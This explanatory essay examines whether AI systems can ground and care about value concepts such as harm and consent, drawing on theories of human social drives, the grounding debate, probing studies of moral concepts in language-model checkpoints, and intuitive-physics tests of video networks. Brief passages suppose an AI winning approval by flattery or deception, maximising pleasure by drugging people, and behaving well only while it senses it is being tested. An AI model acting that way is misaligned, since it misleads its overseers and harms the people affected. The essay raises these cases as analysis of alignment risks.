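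Millidge argues that innate rewards provide very little guidance once a person is fed and safe, so something else must guide what they do. This explains why a book or a new group of friends can change people's values, and why people often fail to act on values they sincerely believe they hold. Millidge calls the theory speculative and expects many details to be wrong.

It is hard to explain why anyone cares about the words. A person can fully understand "honour" and be indifferent to it. Rats help one another without language, and newborns look longer at some helpful acts before they know any words. Byrnes adds that the brain unlearns a desire that no longer predicts any reward, so something innate has to sustain any desire that lasts. A defender could answer that kindness keeps being rewarded because people are kind in return. Someone who moves from a village to a city may find that quoting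 the Bible no longer impresses anyone, but that people still return kindness. That would explain kindness among neighbours, but less easily an anonymous gift to a stranger.

The two theories are largely compatible. Byrnes explains why a child would want a parent's approval, and Millidge explains why one child ends up proud of piety and another of plain speaking. A learner with only physical concepts would need both an innate reward and a community that already uses value words.

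### What designers could copy

Human development shows that a learner can start caring about people without anyone defining "person" or "friend" for it. Crude detectors, a few rewards and a suitable environment can be enough. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers building an AI this way. Software can already recognise faces and speech, and designers could leave out spite and choose whose approval the AI wants. Unlike genes, they could also look inside the trained model, find its concepts of emotions and label them. Turner's argument is therefore weaker for machines than for brains. But evolution had countless attempts, and its failures were not very powerful.

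The results also vary widely, even among humans. Some people care about the suffering of flies, and others feel nothing for people outside their own group. Sympathy can attach to a teddy bear. It can also lead people to look away from someone who is suffering, because that relieves their own discomfort faster than helping does. An AI with the same drives might waste resources on dolls or ignore people who didn't trigger its detectors.

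Even sympathy for the right people would be dangerous by itself. An AI rewarded for human pleasure might put everyone on a heroin drip, so pleasure has the same weakness as other physical stand-ins for welfare. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval restrains such behavior in humans, because it leads people to take pride in respecting others' wishes. However, an AI could get approval by flattery or deception. People who lie to their equals risk getting caught, but a much more powerful AI might not.

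Designers would also have to decide how long to keep training these reactions. If they never stop, the AI may eventually reach situations, perhaps through new technology, where the signals they use as labels no longer match what they intended. If they do stop, the AI's concepts will keep changing as it learns, and reactions it learned for the old concepts may not fit the new ones. Byrnes has no solution to this and expects even his favourite plan to fail.

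## Text-trained models: whether value words need grounding in the world

A language model trained only on text has the opposite problem to the learner with only physical concepts. It has processed millions of sentences about harm and consent but has never seen or touched anything. It can explain why a patient's signature isn't valid consent if the surgeon lied about the operation, but some researchers think its words still mean nothing by themselves. If they are right, giving the physical learner a large collection of text would not give it the concept of consent either.

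### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of unfamiliar characters leads to other strings, never to a meaning. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by relying on that language and on their knowledge of the world, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language.

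Definitions of value words can go in circles too. A dictionary might define "harm" as "injury", "injury" as "damage" and "damage" as "harm". A reader who already knew one of these words could work out the other two. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. Those words must include at least one from every circle.

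In Harnad's solution, a learner stores copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses, which lets it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from similar animals such as donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It learns "stripes" the same way. If someone then told it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. "Zebra" gets its connection to the world from "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad claims that the rest of a language can be built up this way.

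### Could "harm" be built like "zebra"?

The counterfactual definition of harm looks like a combination of this kind. But "worse off" would have to be grounded in sensory experience, and people who are worse off may not look alike. One may have lost a leg and another their savings.

Pain might fill this gap. It is a sensation, so Harnad's method can include it, and people do not need a definition to find it bad. A child could start with its own pain, extend the idea to other people's pain, and then to anything people avoid in the same way, such as losing their savings. The resulting concept would still need adjusting, because a vaccination hurts but usually does people good, and someone can die painlessly.

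A camera can't supply the sensation of pain. A robot could have sensors that detect damage to its body, but their output is a number, and someone would have to decide that high numbers are bad. Harnad accepts that a system might identify and describe everything people can and still not capture subjective meaning. This matters more for the word "harm" than for "zebra", because people can understand "zebra" without knowing what it is like to be one.

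### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself, though it knows only the signals and nothing about the things they refer to, such as coconuts or trees.

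Bender and Koller argue that language models are in the same position. They hold that meaning is a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and that nobody can work out those intentions from the form of the words alone. They expected the octopus to fail when asked something practical, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

That prediction was wrong about language models, which often give sensible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They restate the argument for an octopus that never gets caught, whose messages might still mean nothing except to the people who read them. This version is harder to refute, but it relies entirely on intuition, because no reply from the octopus could count against it. The argument is more convincing if the octopus has to act, for example by bandaging a castaway's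 leg, because it would then have to know which of the things in front of it is a leg.

### Reference through training

Language models turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and training gives words that appear in similar contexts similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the question of what connects these numbers to the world the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding", shown here for the word "consent":

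| Kind of grounding | What it connects "consent" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | actual cases of people consenting |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights and sounds, such as a nod or a spoken yes |
| Relational | other words, such as "permission" and "refuse" |
| Communicative | what the other speaker means, as when a doctor checks which operation a patient has in mind |
| Epistemic | a store of facts, such as a database of medical law |

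"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects words to the things they refer to, solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Harnad's solution connects words to sensory images, but an image of a horse in a learner's memory is one more representation, and something still has to connect it to horses. Harnad himself says that the image in a camera doesn't mean the object it shows.

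In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it for carrying that information. Language models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote their training text. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities, which they know only from books, diagrams and other people.

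Further training can meet the second condition. If developers reward a chatbot for accurate answers about uranium, its success depends on what uranium is like, so training preserves internal states that carry information about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces.

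Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states that refer to things without having a mind or being conscious. A commenter under the post correctly points out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, but this doesn't contradict them, because they don't claim that language models understand anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

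Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory works better for "uranium" than for "harm". When developers train a chatbot to be harmless, they usually reward answers that people, or other models, rate as harmless. Success then depends on the ratings, so the internal state that training selects may refer to what raters call harmful instead of to harm. The difference matters wherever raters are wrong, as English courts were when they treated marriage as consent to sex. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that models' representations refer to things that don't match human concepts.

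Giving the model a body would not necessarily ground its value words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for reference. On their account, reference depends on whether training selects internal states for carrying information that guides successful action. Some recent robots learn from images, language and their own movements together, which should give them states that refer to cups and drawers. But if training counts a robot as successful whenever the cup ends up in the drawer, its success doesn't depend on anyone's welfare.

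### Meaning from relations between words

Another view is that many abstract words don't need a separate connection to the world, because their meaning comes from their relations to other words. People understand "and" if they know that "it is cold and wet" is true only when both parts are, and nobody learns it by looking at examples. Someone can learn "bachelor" from the words "unmarried" and "man". Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models capture many such relations, including informal ones that dictionaries miss.

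"Consent" seems to fit this view well. A person who understands the word knows that people can withdraw consent, that threats invalidate it, and that agreeing to an operation on one ear does not cover the other. All these relations appear in text. The colour concepts of people blind from birth also support the view, because they are similar in many ways to those of sighted people, though blind people learned much of what they know about colour from language.

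However, the network of relations between words has to connect to the world somewhere. A blind person can attach colour words to things they already know, such as surfaces, warmth and fruit. A model could know every relation between "consent", "yes" and "refuse", and so know what follows if the woman in front of a camera has agreed, but still need to work out whether she is nodding. Children who can recite the number words without knowing what they stand for are in a similar position.

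### How models rate words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much people's concepts depend on the senses by comparing people's and models' ratings of words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys. In one, 829 people rated 5,553 words on features such as how good or bad, exciting or concrete they seemed. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced words through six senses and actions of five parts of the body. For these bodily ratings, the study used 4,442 words that were in both surveys.

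The researchers gave almost the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had learned from text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had also learned from images. Each model rated the words four times. When asked about bodily experience, the model kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experienced each word.

The models did best on the feature closest to value, which is how good or bad a word is. Their ratings on this feature correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for GPT-4, 0.90 for GPT-3.5, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM 2. GPT-4's correlations were lower for touch (0.76) and for actions of the hand and arm (0.66).

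Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people, who often disagree with one another. The table shows how many features gave no sign that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

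GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on features that people associate with vision, and the strength of this association explained 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM 2, it explained only 26%. Training on images may have helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways. It is especially doubtful that images explain GPT-4's ratings of sensations inside the body, such as hunger. On these, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, while the other three models did much worse.

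These results show that text contains most of the information about which words people consider good or bad. They don't show that a model could recognise a bad act, which is harder than rating the word "torture". They also don't show that a model experiences anything, since the questions were about what humans experience.

### What comes to mind

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One task again used ratings, this time of how closely 751 nouns related to 14 features, such as colour, emotion and morality. The ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The paper puts the highest score a model could be expected to reach at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the remaining gap is either modest or almost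 zero.

The smaller models showed an odd pattern. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings correlated with people's at −0.16 for sensory features but 0.74 for a group of features that included emotion and morality. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.75. The small model could therefore predict fairly well which words people connect with feelings and morals, but not which ones they connect with colour or taste. A learner with only physical concepts would instead have difficulty with the words connected with feelings and morals.

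The other task gave a very different result. Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, and another model sorted the answers into types. For "justice", one answer might be a feeling of anger and another the word "law". The models listed far more associated words than people did, and far fewer emotions and other inner states. The correlation between any model's answers and people's was at most about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better. A second experiment with different words and categories found a similar gap.

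Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise these aspects of meaning when asked about them, but don't draw on them as people do when answering freely. That fits the results, but the gap between models and people may partly reflect how chatbots make lists. A chatbot trained to give informative answers might list "law" and "fairness" where a person mentions a quarrel with a landlord. Even for concrete words, the best model in the second experiment reached 0.53, compared with 0.92 for people. The languages also differed in the main experiment, where people responded to German words and the models saw English translations.

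The researchers also looked inside two small models and found features of their internal activity that correlated with people's ratings of emotion and other qualities. When they strengthened a feature linked to inner states, the model listed more emotions. So the information was present and could affect the answers, though it had little effect by default.

### What text might leave out

Felt experience is the most obvious thing that text might leave out. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied people who were born unable to feel pain. These people rated the pain in written descriptions of painful events about as highly as other people did, and they also recognised pain in faces. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings and found the videos less upsetting.

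This suggests that people can learn a lot about pain from language without ever feeling it, but that experience helps when nobody describes or shows the pain. A language model might likewise learn that burns hurt but underestimate the pain of an injury that people rarely write about.

Text can also be wrong about those who cannot write. Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns hardly felt pain. A model trained on the medical textbooks of the time would probably have learned this belief. An infant's or animal's pain affects the text only if an adult notices it and writes about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models differ substantially from humans and animals in depending completely on other people's reports.

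### Representing a value and being moved by it

Someone can understand a value without caring about it. An atheist can know exactly what counts as blasphemy and have no wish to avoid it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible for moral judgements. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motive not to do it, while externalists hold that a person could make that judgement and have none.

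Psychopaths are the usual test case. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, which suggests that they knew what was wrong but didn't care. Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that some psychopaths were more willing than other prisoners to approve of direct harm, so psychopathy may affect moral judgement too. An internalist can also say that psychopaths use "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong.

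Emotion is also separate from motivation. A reader can cry over a character in a novel without wanting to do anything about it, and a tired nurse can help a patient while feeling nothing for them. An AI system might therefore protect people reliably without feeling sympathy.

A model trained only to predict text needs the same concept of cruelty to continue a story about a torturer or one about the doctor who treats the victims, and nothing in this training favours the doctor. Similarly, in Byrnes's account of the brain, knowing that a colleague is miserable leads to sympathy if he is a friend and to pleasure if he is an enemy.

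Developers therefore have to connect the concept of harm to behaviour through further training, such as rewarding a chatbot for refusing to help with a poisoning. They could use the same concept to train a model to look for ways to hurt people, and a better understanding of harm would make that model more effective. Even a model that refuses may do so because refusing was rewarded, rather than because the poisoning would harm someone.

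Asking a model to define or rate "cruel" reveals little about what drives its behavior. A better test is to observe what it does when a cruel act would earn a higher score and nothing suggests that it is being watched. This test can still fail, because a model that detects signs of testing may behave well only until the test ends.

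## Order of learning: when physical and moral concepts appear in trained models

Researchers can also look for a concept inside a model without testing its behavior. Doing this at many points in training shows roughly when the concept appears. If a model had to build its moral concepts from physical ones, the physical ones should appear first.

### Checkpoints and probes

A language model starts with random settings, and training adjusts them in many small steps, each based on a batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Many developers keep their checkpoints private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes those of its OLMo models.

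As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers without changing the model. They often first average the lists for a sentence into a single list, h. The probe learns a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, and classifies the sentence as morally loaded if w · h + b is greater than zero. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the model's activity must contain information that separates morally loaded sentences from others.

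A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. It also doesn't show that the model has the concept, because the probe may rely on anything that usually accompanies the concept, as the image classifier in an earlier example relied on snow to identify wolves.

### Moral words and moral meaning

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small language model with 16 layers. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart and ended at step 36,000. By then the model had processed about 76 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 3.5% of its eventual training text. Each probe had to distinguish between the two sentences in nearly identical pairs. The table gives the first checkpoint at which a probe's accuracy, averaged over all layers, reached 70%.

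| What differs | Example | First step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moral word | she betrayed or greeted the woman | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | excellent or terrible food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to protect or to humiliate a brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammar | handed the finished report or handed finished the report | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

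For the third test, Reblitz-Richardson chose fairly mild words that change the moral meaning of the whole sentence. For example, giving your last loaf to a hungry stranger is generous, but giving it to a wealthy one is merely odd.

The last column shows how well a classifier can do by counting words, without using the language model. The easier a test is for this classifier, the earlier the probe succeeds, which makes the onset steps hard to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson therefore warns that the order of onset partly reflects vocabulary, and that the result at step 1,000 does not mean the model can reason about morality by then. Even before training, when the model's settings were random, the probe for moral words was right 59% of the time.

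The order of the last two tests is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson ran the test of moral meaning on four different training/test splits of the sentences. The probe reached 70% at step 4,000 in two of these runs and at step 7,000 in the other two. The grammar test had only one run.

A transfer test deals with part of the vocabulary problem. The sentences about moral meaning come in four types, which vary the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the words that distinguish the pairs in the other three. On the finished model, the probe averaged 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for word counts. At the early checkpoints, accuracy rose from 55% before training to 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, then levelled off at around 82% by step 9,000.

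This is good evidence that the model represents something more general than particular words, but weaker evidence that it combines words to work out what kind of act they describe. A word counter treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, but a language model gives them similar vectors, so a probe might transfer just by detecting the nastier word. The loaf example counts against this explanation, since "hungry" is the less pleasant word but belongs to the kinder act, and accuracy was at least 80% on every type. Comparing the results with those of a probe given only single-word vectors would help to test the explanation further.

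Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether training on moral text makes a model's moral concepts easier to read. The experiment further trained three copies of the checkpoint from step 1,000: one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. The probe for moral words ended at 74% or 75% in all three. But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the copies' internal activity, the probe failed at the lowest noise level in the copy trained on moral statements. After a correction for the strength of each copy's activity, the probe withstood 1.37 units of noise in that copy, compared with 1.75 in the fables copy and 1.87 in the Darwin copy. The difference from the fables copy was only just reliable, but the results give no sign that repeating moral rules to a model makes its moral concepts easier to read.

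### Kinds of moral concern

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the six on the same 37 checkpoints. Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal activity. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely the model relates those concerns, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

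Before training, the average cosine between the moral concerns was 0.06. It rose to 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 at step 36,000. The model's representations of the concerns apparently become more similar early in training, then separate a little. In the finished model the average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The similarity might still reflect emotion rather than morality, because Reblitz-Richardson has not yet compared the moral concerns with emotional sentences that have no moral content.

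These data do not show that the model learns about care before loyalty, or the reverse. All six probes were perfect by step 3,000, and each test had only 16 sentences, so the small differences before then could easily be chance.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven larger models, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. They used short stories to find a direction for each of five concerns, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In the models trained only to predict text, the directions separated relevant posts from comparison posts in all 35 combinations of model and concern. Some separations were small. To meet the paper's minimum standard, a relevant post must score higher than a comparison post slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

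Assistant training changed these directions but did not create them. In Llama 3.1 8B it made care easier to separate, while in Qwen2.5 7B it made all five concerns harder to separate. Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' internal activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations, the answers shifted steadily with the amount added. This showed that the directions can affect what a model does, which a probe alone could not have shown.

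The two papers disagree about how closely models resemble people. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' moral concepts match human judgements and form several distinct concerns instead of a single one about harm. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the grouping the theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. But there are only ten ways to divide six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have given a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

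Differences in method may explain why Yu and colleagues stress separate moral concerns while Reblitz-Richardson stresses what the concerns share. To find the direction for care, Yu and colleagues subtract the model's activity on stories about other concerns or ordinary social conventions, which removes much of what moral stories have in common. Reblitz-Richardson compares each concern with neutral sentences, so what they have in common remains.

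### Grammar comes earlier than the probe suggests

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied grammar without probes. They used 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, an older language model, to compare its next-word predictions in different sentences. For example, a model that has learned about verbs of giving should predict a recipient after "gave … to the" but a place after "went … to the".

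Within its first 100 training steps, the model began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that do not. It separated verbs of giving from verbs of motion after step 100, and handled relative clauses only after step 1,000. Three training runs gave the same order. The model never learned individual verbs before their classes. It distinguished giving from motion about 50 steps before it distinguished one verb of giving from another.

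This conflicts with the idea that a language model learns moral vocabulary first and grammar last. The two models' training steps are not directly comparable, but the grammar test on OLMo probably made grammar seem to be learned later than it was. Its probe averaged the model's activity over the whole sentence, which obscures the word order that the test depends on.

Jian and Manning note that the order they found fits the order in which children are expected to learn grammar, but they leave open whether simpler constructions come first because they are simpler or because they are more common. Researchers could separate these explanations by controlling what a model learns first. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for other kinds of knowledge in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* They gave real concepts invented names so that models could not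 rely on earlier training. When a model first learned which categories belong to which others, its later learning of synonyms and opposites improved by 64%.

A similar experiment could teach a model physical relations first and measure whether it then learns moral ones faster. None of these checkpoint studies tested for physical concepts such as contact or permanence, so they do not show whether language models learn those before or after moral ones.

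### Physical knowledge in models that see images

The best-known comparison of early and late abilities tests fully trained models. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about images and videos. The questions cover 12 abilities, which the researchers arranged according to Jean Piaget's stages of child development. In a question about object permanence, for example, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around, and the model must say where the ball is.

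Li and colleagues tested 230 models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025. Many did worse on the abilities that develop early in Piaget's theory than on those that develop late. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Ability | Piaget's stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3 78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | first | 88 | 53 | 57 | 64 |
| Taking another's viewpoint | third | 92 | 43 | 55 | 71 |
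| Intuitive physics | third | 92 | 59 | 75 | 52 |
| Understanding intentions | fourth | 82 | 85 | 88 | 34 |
| Using tools | fourth | 92 | 97 | 98 | 91 |

As models got larger, they improved on the late abilities, improved much less on most of the early ones, and got worse on viewpoints. To test whether correct answers reflected understanding, Li and colleagues paired 45 questions with altered versions that had the opposite answer. Almost no model did equally well on both versions. GPT-4o, among others, did well on the familiar versions and poorly on the altered ones.

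These scores come from finished models, so they are not direct evidence of the order of learning. The pattern is also less general than the averages suggest. InternVL3 and several models that reason step by step did fairly well on viewpoints and badly on intentions, while GPT-4o did the reverse.

Placing intentions in Piaget's last stage is also questionable, since infants seem to understand something about goals by three months. A high score on questions about intentions is therefore not clear evidence that models learn concepts in the opposite order from children. Such questions may also be easier to answer from text, because people write a lot about what others want.

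The CoreCognition scores are now out of date, and there do not seem to be published scores for the models of 2026. Other tests suggest that some of the weakness lasted into that year. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 112 models on conservation, the understanding that a quantity can stay the same when its appearance changes. Young children who lack it think a taller glass must hold more juice. Each question was paired with one in which the quantity did change, so a model that always answered "the same" would get half of them wrong. People scored 98%, and the paper's conclusion is that the models cannot reason about physical transformation.

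*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports weaknesses in both physical and intent reasoning, which does not fit a simple order where models learn one early and the other late. In *CogGym* (2026), a large collection of experiments from cognitive science, people were more accurate on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the gaps may already be smaller.

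### Networks that learn from video alone

The closest existing system to a learner with only physical concepts is a network that has never processed text. Meta's V-JEPA, for example, learns from unlabelled video. One part converts video into internal representations, and another predicts the representations of patches hidden during training. It does not have to predict the exact pixels, so it can ignore details such as the flicker of leaves.

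Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA much as psychologists test infants, with pairs of videos that were identical except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. The network's "surprise" is the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it then computed from the video. The network is scored as correct on a pair if its surprise is greater for the impossible video.

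V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. A network that predicts pixels and two models that answer in text, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose whichever length of preceding video gave each model its highest score.

Results for a smaller V-JEPA show which physical expectations it had learned:

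| Expectation | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects persist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Objects obey gravity | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Moving objects keep moving | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

V-JEPA did not do significantly better than an untrained network on tests of collisions, or of the expectation that solid objects can't pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect this is because it processes too few frames per second. Whatever the reason, a learner that can't tell possible collisions from impossible ones lacks part of the concept of contact, so V-JEPA does not have the full set of physical primitives.

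Garrido and colleagues found better-than-chance performance after training on only 128 hours of video, and argue that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. Results on a harder test, IntPhys 2, make this conclusion look premature. The test covers permanence, immutability, continuity and solidity in more complex scenes, sometimes with a moving camera, according to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025). *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52% on it. A version trained on just 128 hours scored 54%, and people scored 96%.

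Larger models do not reliably score higher either. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) compared versions of V-JEPA 2 trained on the same videos. The largest scored 88.5% on IntPhys, below a medium-sized version's 96.9%, but it scored higher on GRASP, 65% to 53%.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, raise a more basic doubt about the usual score. It averages surprise over the whole picture, so a network can be right because of something far from the impossible event. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible and measured surprise there. A V-JEPA trained on video from children's head cameras scored about 80% on continuity with the usual method but only 54% with theirs. Their method doesn't always lower scores, since a much larger V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%.

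They also followed another V-JEPA through its training on head-camera video. At step 10,000, it was right on 24 of 150 pairs only when they measured surprise where the violation happened, and on 19 others only when they averaged surprise over the whole picture. The two measures agreed on 89% of pairs before training, 59% at step 12,000 and 89% again at the end. Surprise at the right places grew stronger during training, but accuracy improved only modestly. Probe scores for moral words in OLMo rose quickly and then stayed high, but these measurements don't show a similarly clear point at which a network learns that objects persist.

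### Goals, helping and harm

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests expectations about agents, using scenes modelled on infant experiments. In a typical scene, an agent repeatedly goes to one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes a comparison by Stojnić and colleagues, who found that infants expect an agent to direct its actions at an object, while AI models often expect it to direct them at a location. We would expect this mistake from a learner that represents where agents go but not their goals.

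According to its title, a 2022 workshop paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (cited in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly*, 2025) solves the benchmark using a Bayesian theory of mind. This approach is closely related to inverse planning, in which the designer supplies the concepts of agent and goal. If this solution was also given those concepts, it doesn't show that a network could learn them from video.

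Nobody seems to have shown that a network trained only on video represents helping or harm. The closest work, *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), further trains V-JEPA 2.1 on people's choices of the odd one out among three social videos. Afterwards, the network's choices match people's for some sets of videos and not for others. But the people already had social concepts, so any match may come from their choices rather than from the video.

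This lack of evidence is only weak evidence that the networks lack such concepts. Much of V-JEPA's training video shows people cooking, repairing things and following tutorials, so representing goals could well improve its predictions. Researchers could look for a concept of helping with a transfer test like Reblitz-Richardson's. They would train a probe on films in which one shape pushes another towards its goal, then test it on films in which the helper moves an obstacle instead. The change of scene matters because a model can appear to understand helping by relying on visual cues, as with the cue-based model that Ullman and colleagues tested.

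### Children and training data

Children learn about objects and goals well before they learn words such as "betray". A language model can separate sentences containing such words after about two billion tokens, but there is no comparable figure for its physical concepts. Two billion tokens is early in training, but it is far more language than children hear, which by a common estimate is fewer than 100 million words by age 13.

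Much of the difference plausibly comes from the training data. People rarely write that a cup still exists after someone shuts the cupboard, because readers already know it, but they often write about betrayal, cruelty and blame. Models that answer questions about images also learn mainly from text. Images are usually added later in training, and a single photograph can't show that a hidden object persists.

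Video has the opposite bias. Knowing that a ball will keep rolling helps a model predict what a patch of video will contain a moment later, but knowing that one person is trying to help another rarely does. The training clips are also short. Xu and Cai treat each as lasting about two seconds, whereas viewers of Heider and Simmel's film had two and a half minutes to work out who was bullying whom.

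Differences in data do not explain everything. Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of head-camera video from three children, so that it would learn from roughly what a child sees. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. The model had less video than a single child sees in two months of waking life, and the recordings began at six months of age, when infants already know a good deal about objects. But V-JEPA 2 trained on far more video than any child sees and scored hardly better. Su and colleagues suggest that children learn physics partly by comparing what they see with how they move, and propose training networks on records of actions as well as video.
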